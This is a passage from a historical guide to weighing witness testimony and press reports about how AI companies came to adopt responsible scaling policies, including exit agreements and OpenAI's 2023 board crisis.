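Christiano is the only other person who would know about the conversation in late 2022. He discussed RSPs for nearly half an hour in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview from autumn 2023. Asked to introduce the idea, he explained what the policies were for and said he had "sort of been pushing for labs to adopt" them. He said that Anthropic had written one and that he had been talking to others, whom he wouldn't discuss. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post from October 2023, he wrote that he had recently been "refining this idea and advocating for it", but he didn't say when this work began or with whom.

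"Refining" is a modest word for something that METR and Anthropic both largely credited to him. He may have been modest by temperament, or he may have thought the idea belonged to safety researchers in general. Neither statement confirms or contradicts Amodei's date, which so far has only one source.

In a remark that bears on the surge, Christiano told Patel that he was more excited about changing policy than he had been two years earlier, partly because people were better prepared for it. He was talking about governments and a possible pause in AI development, not about how RSPs began. Still, it shows that one of the main designers of RSPs thought policy change had become more feasible, which may have affected how hard he pushed companies to adopt them.

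It would be a mistake to cite Nick Joseph's interview as an Anthropic founder's confirmation that RSPs date from 2020, because the interviewer gave that account. Joseph, who leads model training at Anthropic and was among those who left OpenAI to found it, spoke to Rob Wiblin on 30 May 2024 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Wiblin said the idea had been around for a couple of years, that people had fleshed it out "maybe after 2020 or so", and that METR had advocated it. He also dated Anthropic's policy to "last October", though it had come out in September. Joseph corrected him on another point, telling him that Google DeepMind's framework was already out, but did not dispute the rest. He then warned that the policy was "not my direct role" and that colleagues knew the details better.

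Joseph is a better witness to what he saw himself. He recalled that before ChatGPT many AI researchers thought the technology was very powerful, but the rest of the world hadn't caught on and there was less commercial pressure. He also said that once the policy was in force, someone on a safety team asked him about once a week when Anthropic would have a model that needed the ASL-3 safeguards, because a late safeguard could hold up a release. This is evidence that the policy affected the company, but it doesn't help explain why Anthropic adopted it.

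Amodei has described the origin differently to different audiences. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Dario Amodei Anthropic CEO on Claude AGI the Future of AI Humanity*, 2024), he presented the policy as a solution Anthropic had worked out with METR and Christiano. At the Council on Foreign Relations a few months later, he said Anthropic had been the first to publish and commit to such a policy, and he didn't mention METR or Christiano in that answer.

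| Date | Speaker and audience | Who gets credit, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Christiano, writing for AI safety readers | Himself, for refining and advocating the idea |
| Autumn 2023 | Christiano, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | Himself, for pushing labs to adopt it; Anthropic, for writing a policy |
| 1 November 2023 | Amodei, to governments at Bletchley | The Alignment Research Center, for first suggesting it; himself, for the safety levels and several drafts |
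| 30 May 2024 | Wiblin, interviewing Joseph for 80,000 Hours | METR, for advocating it |
| Late 2024 | Amodei, on the Lex Fridman Podcast | Anthropic, METR and Christiano, for working it out together |
| December 2024 | Amodei, in Anthropic's own video | Himself and Christiano, for the first discussion; Christiano, for the design |
| 2025 | Amodei, at the Council on Foreign Relations | Anthropic, for going first and leading others to follow |
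| February 2026 | Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* | Himself and METR, for developing and pitching it in 2023 |

In 2025 Amodei gave his own company more of the credit, and an outside group less, than he had in November 2023. Both accounts could be true, since the Alignment Research Center could have suggested the idea, through Christiano, in a conversation with Amodei, and Anthropic could then have been first to publish. He was also answering different questions. At the Council the host, Michael Froman, had said that a cynic would call Anthropic's sense of mission marketing and had asked for counterexamples, so it was natural for Amodei to talk about what Anthropic had done first. But someone who found only the 2025 talk would be misled about where the policy came from.

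In that talk, Amodei incorrectly said that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. Only OpenAI moved that quickly, and by the Seoul summit Google DeepMind was the only other company with a detailed policy. The error makes Anthropic look more influential than it was, so each of his recollections of who followed whom needs checking against the dates.

The wording of a question also affects which cause comes up in the answer. The natural answer to "Whose idea was it?" is a person. Elsewhere in the founders' video, one founder recalls going with Amodei to the White House in 2023, where Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told them in effect that the government was now watching. Another says that public feeling about AI has shifted dramatically. The founders remembered the outside pressure, but Amodei didn't mention it when a colleague asked about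 the RSP. Perhaps it had no part in the policy, or perhaps he would have mentioned it if the colleague had asked why Anthropic published in September. Interviews about who had the idea will tend to favour the insider account whatever happened.

### Karnofsky on whether RSPs were meant to bring about a pause

Holden Karnofsky set out the purpose of RSPs in October 2023 and again in February 2026, so readers can compare his later recollection with what he wrote at the time.

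In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months helping get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He said that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately. Since many people disagreed, he saw RSPs as a compromise and "an opportunity for wide consensus that pausing under certain conditions would be good". He thought this consensus would also make it easier to get well-designed regulation.

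In his 2026 post he wrote that he had "collaborated with METR to develop and pitch" the idea, and listed three goals for RSPs: to push companies to get safeguards ready in time, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build a shared understanding of the risks. He added that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal", though critics at the time had assumed it was.

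The two posts are compatible, because in 2023 he hoped for agreement that would lead to regulation, and a pause that governments enforce is different from one a company imposes on itself. In both posts, he also expected company policies to serve as a minimum for regulation if political support was strong, and to be worth having anyway if it was weak. METR's original post supports him as well, since it allowed for a company to keep scaling in some circumstances if its rivals' scaling was too dangerous and the company had tried everything else to stop them.

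The emphasis did change. Agreement on when to pause was central to the 2023 post, where he called it "extremely valuable", but it isn't among the three goals he listed in 2026. By then he had spent about a year pushing Anthropic to move away from its stricter commitments and had led the work on the new policy, so a recollection that a voluntary pause had never been the point suited his case.

This needn't involve dishonesty. The political scientist Gregory Markus studied a panel of Americans who had given their views on political issues in 1973. In 1982 interviewers asked them for their current views and what they had thought nine years before. Their recollections were closer to their 1982 views than to their 1973 answers. People seem to work out their past opinions partly from their present ones, and Karnofsky may have done the same with his reasons.

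Karnofsky said he was reporting only his own thinking. Other people involved gave a pause more weight. Christiano wrote in October 2023 that Anthropic's policy reduced risk partly by "increasing the probability of a pause" if safeguards weren't ready, although he said the aim was never to get into that position. According to Amodei, the idea started as a cap on scaling until researchers had solved certain problems, which amounts to a voluntary pause. Karnofsky and Amodei could both be right, because Karnofsky was describing his work with METR in 2023, and by then thresholds had replaced the cap. His post is therefore weak evidence about what Amodei and Christiano wanted in late 2022.

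### The witnesses' interests

All four witnesses have ties to Anthropic. Amodei runs the company and Joseph helped found it. When Christiano spoke to Patel, he was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel that had no financial stake in the company and would later choose most of its board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. He disclosed in a 2023 post that through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a commenter asked how far that explained his preference for RSPs over an immediate pause. At the time he worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP.

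The accounts may still be accurate despite these ties. Christiano listed several weaknesses in Anthropic's policy while he was a trustee, including "extremely rough and preliminary" tests and the lack of independent oversight of changes. But all four have reason to prefer a story in which thoughtful people saw the danger early, and none would gain from saying that the company had needed a policy to show to worried politicians. They also know one another, and some worked on the policy together, so their similar accounts are much weaker evidence than four independent ones. An account from a British official who dealt with the companies in 2023, or from someone at OpenAI who argued against having a policy, would add more than one from a fifth person in the same circle.

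### What the recollections are good for

Recollections are most reliable as a source of names. At Bletchley, Amodei didn't name the co-founder who had worked on the policy with him. In the video, the founder listing the people behind the big ideas mentions "Sam" and "Jared", presumably Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Either could be the co-founder, so someone with access to the company's files could start with their messages from the summer of 2023, and with Amodei's and Christiano's from the last quarter of 2022.

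Recollections can also preserve designs that the authors dropped. No published policy contains the single cap, and a founder polishing the company's history would have little reason to invent a first attempt that he and Christiano found strange. Knowing about the cap also helps date documents, since an undated memo that proposes one limit on scaling and doesn't mention a series of levels probably comes from the earliest stage of the work.

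An admission deserves extra weight only if it hurts the speaker at the time it is made. Karnofsky conceded in 2026 that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic would pause on its own under some conditions, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". This is a real concession about Anthropic's conduct, and it agrees with a reader's earlier comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post of the company's 2023 announcements, that the presentation had been "misleading in practice" about pausing. Karnofsky also wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first design if he had believed, as he says many people do, that loosening the policy later is dishonourable. That is hardly an admission, because it defends his treating the first policy as a draft and so helps to justify the new one.

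Amodei's remark that the scheme would do better coming from a third party is more persuasive, because it makes ARC Evals look less independent of Anthropic and he had nothing obvious to gain by saying it. It also lends some support to Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that it had meant from the beginning for other companies to adopt similar policies. Anthropic made that claim while defending a rewrite of its policy, but Amodei had described the same aim fourteen months earlier, when there was no rewrite to defend.

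## Using the testimony of former employees

The people who have described the RSP's origins in most detail all have ties to Anthropic. Few former employees have said anything about how the scaling policies came about, although they would be a good alternative source because they knew the companies from inside and many no longer depend on them. The best recollection from a former employee is about the tests that came before the policies.

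### A forum exchange about 2022

In the founders' video of December 2024, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that other labs had "almost immediately" cloned the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. A forum user who posted excerpts from the video guessed that Clark meant dangerous capability evaluations, and doubted that other companies had got these from Anthropic.

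A former member of an OpenAI team replied that, as far as he could tell, such evaluations began in summer 2022 at all three leading companies, and that his own team had come up with the idea. He remembered discussions between two colleagues, Beth Barnes and Jade Leung, and thinking at the time that it was mostly their idea, or perhaps also that of a colleague called Cullen. He said they might have got it from Anthropic, but it hadn't seemed that way to him. In an update, he added that the safety researcher Evan Hubinger had apparently joined Anthropic a few months before that summer, so perhaps Anthropic had started its team then and word had reached OpenAI without his knowing.

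Another reader thought Hubinger had joined in late 2022 and linked to Hubinger's January 2023 post announcing the move. The first commenter marked his update as false and explained that he had misread the dates. The second reader recalled that Leung and someone called Jan, presumably Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, had proposed dangerous capability evaluations in April 2022, and said the idea was new to him. By his account, Barnes started in June what became METR, and when she tried to recruit him in August, he knew of no team already doing the work.

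Some copies of this thread leave out the commenters' names, so anyone citing it should take them from the original page. The reader who made the correction is Lawrence Chan, a researcher who has worked at METR, and the same comment appears on his forum page. The first commenter is almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo. Under a later post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a user called Daniel wrote that "our team" got dangerous capability testing going in 2022. Kokotajlo was on OpenAI's governance team until he resigned in April 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, the May 2023 paper with contributors from all three companies, lists both him and Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, as authors.

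### What the exchange shows about precursors

The exchange is good evidence that people at OpenAI were proposing these tests in the spring of 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT came out. Both men remember it, and both name Leung. Their accounts aren't fully independent, because Chan had read Kokotajlo's comment before he wrote his own. But Chan supplied the month and remembered hearing the idea for the first time, and he can't have taken either detail from Kokotajlo.

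Kokotajlo's claim about all three companies is much weaker. He worked at only one of them, and Chan recalled no publicly known team of this kind anywhere in August. A dated record partly supports Kokotajlo's claim. Barnes's list of her forum posts includes one from 19 March 2023 about her group's evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude, so by then the group had tested models from two of the companies. But that date is some months after the summer Kokotajlo remembered, and hers was an outside group.

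Kokotajlo's mistake about Hubinger came from misreading a date, not from a faulty memory. Working from the wrong date, he began to consider how the idea might have travelled from Anthropic to OpenAI. One dated announcement was enough to remove the reason for his theory, but historians can build much larger theories on the same kind of mistake.

Neither man described a decision to adopt a scaling policy. Adopting one requires somebody with authority over training and release to promise to act on test results, and nobody had made that promise about the tests in 2022 and early 2023. METR later wrote, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that its work on GPT-4 and Claude had been "informal pilots" and that nobody should consider METR to have audited either model. Kokotajlo remembered colleagues discussing evaluations, but not executives agreeing to stop training if a model failed one.

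Somebody in the safety researchers' circle was thinking along these lines in 2022, as the insider account requires. But the timing counts against the simplest version of that account, in which having the right people inside was enough. OpenAI had people proposing the tests by April 2022, yet it didn't announce that a policy was coming until October 2023. Something else had to change in those eighteen months, which might have been public pressure, Anthropic's example or a model capable enough to make the question urgent.

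OpenAI's discussions may also have influenced Anthropic's policy through Barnes and Christiano. Barnes left OpenAI and set up her evaluation group within Christiano's Alignment Research Center in the middle of 2022, and Amodei says he and Christiano first discussed limits on scaling late that year. Christiano could well have had Barnes's tests in mind. A cap on scaling would naturally turn into a series of thresholds once someone could measure whether a model had crossed one. No witness has said that this happened, and Barnes and Christiano are the people to ask.

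### Questions to ask of any witness

- *What post did they hold, and when?* Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI covers both the early evaluation work and the publication of the Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Someone who left in 2022 could describe only the former, and someone hired in 2024 would have learned about both from colleagues.
- *Did they see the decision or hear about it?* People tend to assume that anyone who worked at a company knows what happened there. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that "I could never really tell what we had promised". If staff couldn't find out what the company had promised, most of them won't know why it made the promise.
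- *When did they first say so?* Kokotajlo was writing at least two years after the discussions he described, long enough for memory to go badly wrong. He was also answering a rival company's claim to have been first. Barnes explained her group's project in a talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, which she gave by May 2023, and someone who wants to know what she was aiming at then should prefer the talk to anything she says now.
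- *What were they free to say?* A witness may have signed one agreement on joining and another on leaving, with different restrictions in each.
- *What did they stand to gain or lose?* On his forum profile, Kokotajlo writes that he quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Crediting OpenAI staff with a good idea does nothing for his case against the company, which makes the credit more believable. On the other hand, it was his own team.

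### What leavers have said about each policy

No former OpenAI employee appears to have published a detailed account of how the company came to write and adopt the Preparedness Framework, though several were well placed to do so. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's dangerous capability testing (Lawfare, *Steven Adler*), left late in 2024 after four years there (Fortune, 2025). His public statement on leaving was about the whole industry. He called the race towards artificial general intelligence "a very risky gamble" and said no lab knew how to keep such a system working towards human goals. His long interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* covers the development of GPT-3 and GPT-4, the company's changing culture and its move away from nonprofit control. He is therefore a good witness to the setting in which OpenAI wrote the framework, and a promising person to ask about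 the framework itself.

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that his reasons for leaving were mostly about the work he wanted to do next. Rosie Campbell, who worked with Brundage and also worked on dangerous capability evaluations, later testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 about weak internal security and pressure to release products, but this evidence concerns how the company behaved, not how its framework began.

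One recollection may connect the early discussions to the framework's text. In his comment on the safety-testing post, Kokotajlo remembered arguing in 2022 that the evaluations would be "worse than useless" unless they came to include fine-tuning, which here means extra training to bring out an ability that a model might not otherwise show. He wrote that his colleagues had agreed and said they would get there eventually. The post's author, who had also worked at OpenAI, credited it as the only company to have committed to testing versions of its models specially trained for a dangerous task, though he found little evidence that it was doing so.

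Kokotajlo remembers arguing inside OpenAI that a model may have more dangerous abilities than it shows in tests, and the same argument appears in a commitment the company made later. This may be a case of a junior team member's point becoming a company rule. It could also be a coincidence, because anyone who thinks hard about testing for dangerous abilities soon notices the same problem. Kokotajlo also told the story after OpenAI had made the commitment, which may have influenced his memory of asking for it. A message from 2022 containing the argument would confirm that he made it, and the framework's drafters could say whether it influenced them.

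No former employee seems to have given an account of how Anthropic drafted or approved its RSP, either. David Duvenaud worked with a team at Anthropic that built evaluations. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), he explained that these evaluations were meant to help make the case required by responsible scaling policies that a model would not be dangerous under a wide range of conditions, which he called "a really hard claim to support". His talk helps show what it took to carry out such a policy a year after Anthropic adopted it, but it covers new tests rather than the decisions of 2023.

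Outside criticism is easily mistaken for testimony. For example, the post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic of quietly dropping commitments from the RSP, including the commitment to define safety levels in advance, which version 2.1 removed. Readers can check such charges against the published versions of the policy, so the argument would be no stronger if an insider had made it. It also concerns what happened to the policy after 2023.

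The former employee best placed to describe the RSP's origins may be Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI rather than Anthropic. She later ran ARC Evals, which disclosed in September 2023 that it had helped Anthropic write the first version, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Daniel Filan's July 2024 interview, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, covers METR's policy work and its relations with the labs. Sorting witnesses by former employer would put Barnes under OpenAI, but she could say little about its Preparedness Framework because she left more than a year before it existed. Christiano and Anthropic's founders also used to work at OpenAI, so former employees who agree about the RSP may all belong to the small group that wrote it.

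There is no known account by a former Google DeepMind employee of how the Frontier Safety Framework originated. This finding is weaker than the one for OpenAI, because reporters and podcast hosts have shown far more interest in former OpenAI employees. A researcher could check which of the fifteen people named in the framework have since left Google DeepMind and write to them.

### What the exit agreements restricted

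In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke its terms, could lose equity they had already earned.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. In the forum thread *simeon_c's Shortform*, he estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He said he had wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. Few people would give up that much without knowing what they wanted to say, so presumably most of those asked to sign did so.

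Sam Altman responded that OpenAI was already changing its exit paperwork and that former employees who were worried about an old agreement could contact him. The company then released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, except where it had also promised not to criticise the employee. It later wrote that it had never cancelled anyone's vested (already earned) equity. Even if that is true, the threat of cancellation could still keep people quiet.

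Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its former staff had signed non-disparagement terms too, in severance agreements. It told them they were free to disclose the terms, admitted that some agreements had been unclear about this, and promised not to enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. The promise did not release them from the terms entirely, so a former employee who wanted to say that Anthropic had adopted the RSP mainly to impress governments might reasonably wonder whether that counts as a safety concern.

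Confidentiality terms matter at least as much as non-disparagement terms to a researcher who wants to know how a policy came about. The releases of 2024 dealt with non-disparagement terms, which stop people from criticising a company. Confidentiality terms stop people from revealing what they learned there. Kokotajlo explained in the same thread that he took on no new obligations when he left but was still bound by what he had signed when he joined. He could call the Preparedness Framework a public relations exercise, if he thought so, but describing the meeting at which executives agreed to it might break that earlier agreement. The releases therefore freed former employees to give opinions about the policies, but not necessarily to describe the events that led to them.

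Some former employees say less than their agreements allow because they are unsure what the terms cover. One participant in the thread had met many people who shared almost nothing about the organisation for this reason. Current staff also face limits. Brundage said he left OpenAI partly because it was hard to publish on every topic he cared about, though he thought some constraints were reasonable and had helped write the company's policies on publishing.

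### Who chooses to speak

Before the summer of 2024, these agreements allowed former employees to say, at least in general terms, that their company had adopted its policy out of conviction, but not that it had done so for appearances. Favourable remarks from that period therefore deserve less weight than they would if everyone had been free to speak, and the lack of complaints deserves almost none. The bias favours the insider account because it is more flattering to say that a company acted out of concern than that it acted in response to press attention.

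Once former employees are free to speak, their testimony is biased in the opposite direction, toward critics. People who leave a company angry have a reason to give interviews, while those who leave content to start a business or work for a government are usually busy and want to stay on good terms with former colleagues. Reporters also look for critics, because a researcher resigning in alarm is newsworthy.

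Suppose that twenty people left a company after watching it write its scaling policy. Ten think it acted on principle, and ten think it wanted to look good. Six of the critics would speak publicly if they could, but only one of the others would. While the agreements hold, a reader hears from one former employee, who praises the company. After the release, the reader hears from seven, six of whom are scathing, even though opinion among the twenty was evenly divided throughout.

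A change in tone among former OpenAI employees after May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had changed their minds or that the company had changed. Counting how many former employees take each side is no more reliable. A researcher should put more weight on statements that conflict with a person's reason for coming forward, such as a critic saying that the executives sincerely meant everything in the policy, or a satisfied former employee recalling a colleague's worry about how it would look at the summit.

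### Interviewing a new witness

A researcher might begin by approaching Leung. Kokotajlo and Chan both say she was among those who proposed the evaluations at OpenAI, and she later joined the UK's AI Safety Institute, so she may know something of both the company's side and the government's. She may also have reasons to be discreet about them, having worked for both.

Before the interview, the interviewer should read and date all the public documents and build a chronology, but shouldn't send it to the witness, who might then remember the chronology instead of the events. The witness can help by finding any calendars, diaries and messages they were entitled to keep. The interviewer should also ask which agreements the witness signed and settle in advance which subjects they can't discuss. The notes should distinguish "I can't talk about that" from "I don't know."

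The interviewer should open with a question that doesn't suggest an answer, such as "How did OpenAI come to have a Preparedness Framework?" Asking whether Anthropic's policy pushed OpenAI into writing its own would be a leading question. After the witness has told the story without interruption, the interviewer can go back and ask "How do you know?" about each important statement. This separates what the witness saw from what colleagues told them or what they later read in the press.

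Questions about names and dates come after that. To date a draft, the interviewer can ask whether the witness had already read Anthropic's policy when they first saw the draft. Questions about the policy's adoption and timing should be separate from the question of whose idea it was. It also helps to ask who argued against the policy, because people remember arguments, and opponents are witnesses whom the official acknowledgements are unlikely to list.

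The interviewer should produce the documents only after the witness has answered from memory. If a dated email leads the witness to correct an answer, the notes should record both versions, since the size of the error helps in judging the answers that can't be checked against emails.

Each witness should give an account alone, before hearing anyone else's, and interviewers should ask whom they have already discussed the matter with. In the forum exchange, Kokotajlo and Chan agreed about Leung, but their agreement would have counted for more if they had answered separately. They differed slightly over her partner in the idea, with Kokotajlo naming Barnes and Chan naming Jan, and that difference would have been worth following up with all three. When separate accounts conflict, the interviewer can ask each witness about the point again without revealing who gave the other version, and ask what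 record might show which is right.

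## Reading the press reports on OpenAI's 2023 board crisis

Former OpenAI employees have said little about how the company came to write its Preparedness Framework, but they have told reporters far more about the board crisis that happened while the company was writing it. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he resigned a few hours later. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had become interim chief executive and that the news appeared to have surprised Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company. More than 700 employees joined a campaign for Altman's return, and on 21 November the board agreed to rehire him.

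The dismissal came 22 days after OpenAI announced that a policy was coming and 31 days before the company published it. Historians of safety policy may be tempted to explain a poorly documented decision by the quarrel, because the quarrel took place in the same weeks and is much better documented.

### Did the crisis affect the framework?

No published account of the crisis appears to link it to the framework. This isn't strong evidence against a link, because the reporters who wrote at greatest length focused mostly on Altman. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal wrote his biography. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated him for the New Yorker, treat the firing as key to understanding him and his leadership, according to the introduction to their interview in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

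Anyone who argues for a link therefore has to rely on the dates, which are weak evidence. A company that announces a policy in late October will probably publish it within a few months, so publication on 18 December was about as likely without the crisis as with it. The crisis may have moved the date by a week or two in either direction. Executives fighting over who ran the company had less time for a safety policy, but the leaders who came back had a reason to look responsible quickly.

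The framework's text is slightly better evidence that the crisis shaped it. It gives OpenAI's board the right to reverse the chief executive's safety decisions, which looks like a response to the crisis a month earlier. But the board already had authority over the chief executive, and a policy drafted without a crisis would also have needed to describe the board's role. A draft from before 17 November that contained the clause would show that the crisis didn't cause it. If the clause was missing from that draft, the crisis would be a plausible cause, but so would ordinary redrafting.

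One episode from the weeks before the dismissal bears on why OpenAI wanted a policy. In October 2023 Helen Toner, one of the directors, co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She said in 2024 that the paper had enraged Altman and that he had lied to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024). Toner is hardly neutral, but Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, later recalled discussing with Altman whether to ask her to leave. So in the month OpenAI announced its policy, an unfavourable safety comparison with Anthropic had caused conflict between Altman and a director. This gives only slight support to the account in which competition drove OpenAI to follow Anthropic, since most chief executives would object to a director who praised a rival in print, whatever the subject.

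### Following Sutskever's memo to its source

A reported claim can be no more reliable than its original source. To check one, a researcher traces it through each retelling to an eyewitness or a document made at the time. Sutskever's memo to the directors is a good case to practise on because he has since explained under oath how he put it together.

In December 2023 the Washington Post reported that a few senior leaders had gone to the board that autumn with complaints about Altman, including that he had been psychologically abusive. The leaders were anonymous, so readers could not tell how many of them had seen what they described.

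The memo came to light in March 2025, when the Wall Street Journal ran an extract from Hagey's book. Thezvi's newsletter *OpenAI #12* summarises Hagey's account, in which Sutskever had collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies and other bad behaviour, mostly backed by screenshots from Murati's Slack. The newsletter's writer thinks Altman deserved to be fired. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) adds that Sutskever sent the examples to Toner as self-destructing PDFs. In May 2025, Karen Hao published *Empire of AI*. In an extract quoted at length in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Sutskever tells three directors that he doesn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence.

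Lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. He said that the memo was 52 pages long and that he had sent it to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Toner, in a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. The directors had asked him for supporting screenshots, most or all of which came from Murati.

In April 2026, the New Yorker published Farrow and Marantz's investigation, which drew on what Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* describes as seventy pages that Sutskever had compiled. These pages probably combine the document in the deposition with a second one. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* describes them as covering both Altman and Brockman, and Sutskever had testified that he wrote a separate memo about Brockman. That memo may account for the eighteen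 pages not in the deposition document.

Sutskever's memo alleged, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and setting people against each other. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and Lightcap may have heard it from someone else. A journalist who quotes the memo accurately is therefore still at least three steps away from anyone who was at Y Combinator.

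Several of the reports therefore trace back to one memo, and most of the memo's material came from Murati. When the Journal, the deposition and the New Yorker all cite the same screenshot, they count as one source, Murati. The Verge Today (2026) says that, by some accounts, she more or less started the internal conversation about Altman. The screenshots are contemporaneous records and good evidence that people sent the messages. But Murati chose which ones to pass on and Sutskever chose which to include, so the screenshots can't show the rest of the conversation.

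Some of the evidence does not come from Murati. Sutskever was describing his own experience when he said that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The New Yorker reporters also had notes by Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) lists him and Sutskever among the staff whose memos the reporters used. Amodei's notes are more independent of Murati than Sutskever's memo, although he and Sutskever had been colleagues and he now runs a competitor.

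Press reports can also change what a witness said. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the court he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. In his deposition seven months earlier, he said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and that he gathered the screenshots after the directors asked for them. He may have claimed more at trial, or Reuters may have merged two statements. The trial transcript would show which. If he did collect evidence for a year, he began around the time of ChatGPT's release, which matters to researchers who hope to use the evidence to date arguments over safety.

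### Safety, candour, management or a personal quarrel

The first long press accounts tended to explain Sam Altman's firing by concerns about AI safety. In November 2023 McMillan and Seetharaman argued in the Wall Street Journal that effective altruism, with its calls for slower progress in AI, had influenced the decision. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. In March 2025 the same newspaper ran Hagey's extract. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey attributed the firing partly to power struggles.

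The directors have been fairly consistent. Their statement on the day they fired Altman was about his candour. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner, in testimony for the 2026 trial, said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. People had attacked her for the board's original explanation, which gave her a reason to repeat it. Still, her account is somewhat more credible because she kept to it for two and a half years, when colleagues and documents could have contradicted it.

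Murati's reported complaints were about management. In Hagey's account, as thezvi gives it, Brockman reported to Murati but went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she raised this with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until she said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. Murati publicly supported Altman's return that November. This doesn't refute the complaints, since she could have thought he managed badly without wanting the board to fire him the way it did. But it does mean that readers shouldn't assume she endorsed the board's decision because she supplied its evidence.

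There was also a personal quarrel. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave over her paper, but McCauley had not said this. Altman conceded part of the background in March 2024, when he said he should have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care".

These explanations overlap, especially safety and candour. Suppose a chief executive tells a director that a product has passed a safety review when it hasn't. The director may think the product harmless and still conclude that she can no longer trust him. If she fired him, she would truthfully give candour as the reason, although the lie was about safety. Hagey reported allegations of this kind involving the Deployment Safety Board, the joint committee with Microsoft that had to approve some releases. Hao reported a complaint that also combined conduct and safety: Sutskever thought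 Altman's behaviour was ruining any chance of sound decisions about safety.

### What OpenAI published of the law firm's review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of about six paragraphs.

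According to that summary, WilmerHale found that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately given its reasons. Readers who remember the review as clearing Altman tend to forget this last finding. WilmerHale in effect accepted that the directors acted because they thought he had not been candid, but that doesn't establish whether they were right.

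Toner and McCauley said at the time that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Their statement appears in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), which has the same headline as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) and probably the same news agency text. A researcher should count the two articles as one source.

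It isn't clear that a full report exists. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report that OpenAI did not publish. In its summary, OpenAI mentions only that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times. Techzine, covering the New Yorker investigation, says that no written report was released, which could mean either that OpenAI withheld one or that the lawyers never wrote one. Six people involved told the New Yorker that the review seemed designed to limit transparency.

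Even if OpenAI has a report and publishes it, it may not help much in explaining how the framework originated. The committee asked why the directors had fired Altman, and its finding about product safety concerns only that decision. People at the top of OpenAI may still have been arguing about safety in 2023, and their arguments may have affected the policy.

### How the reporters worked

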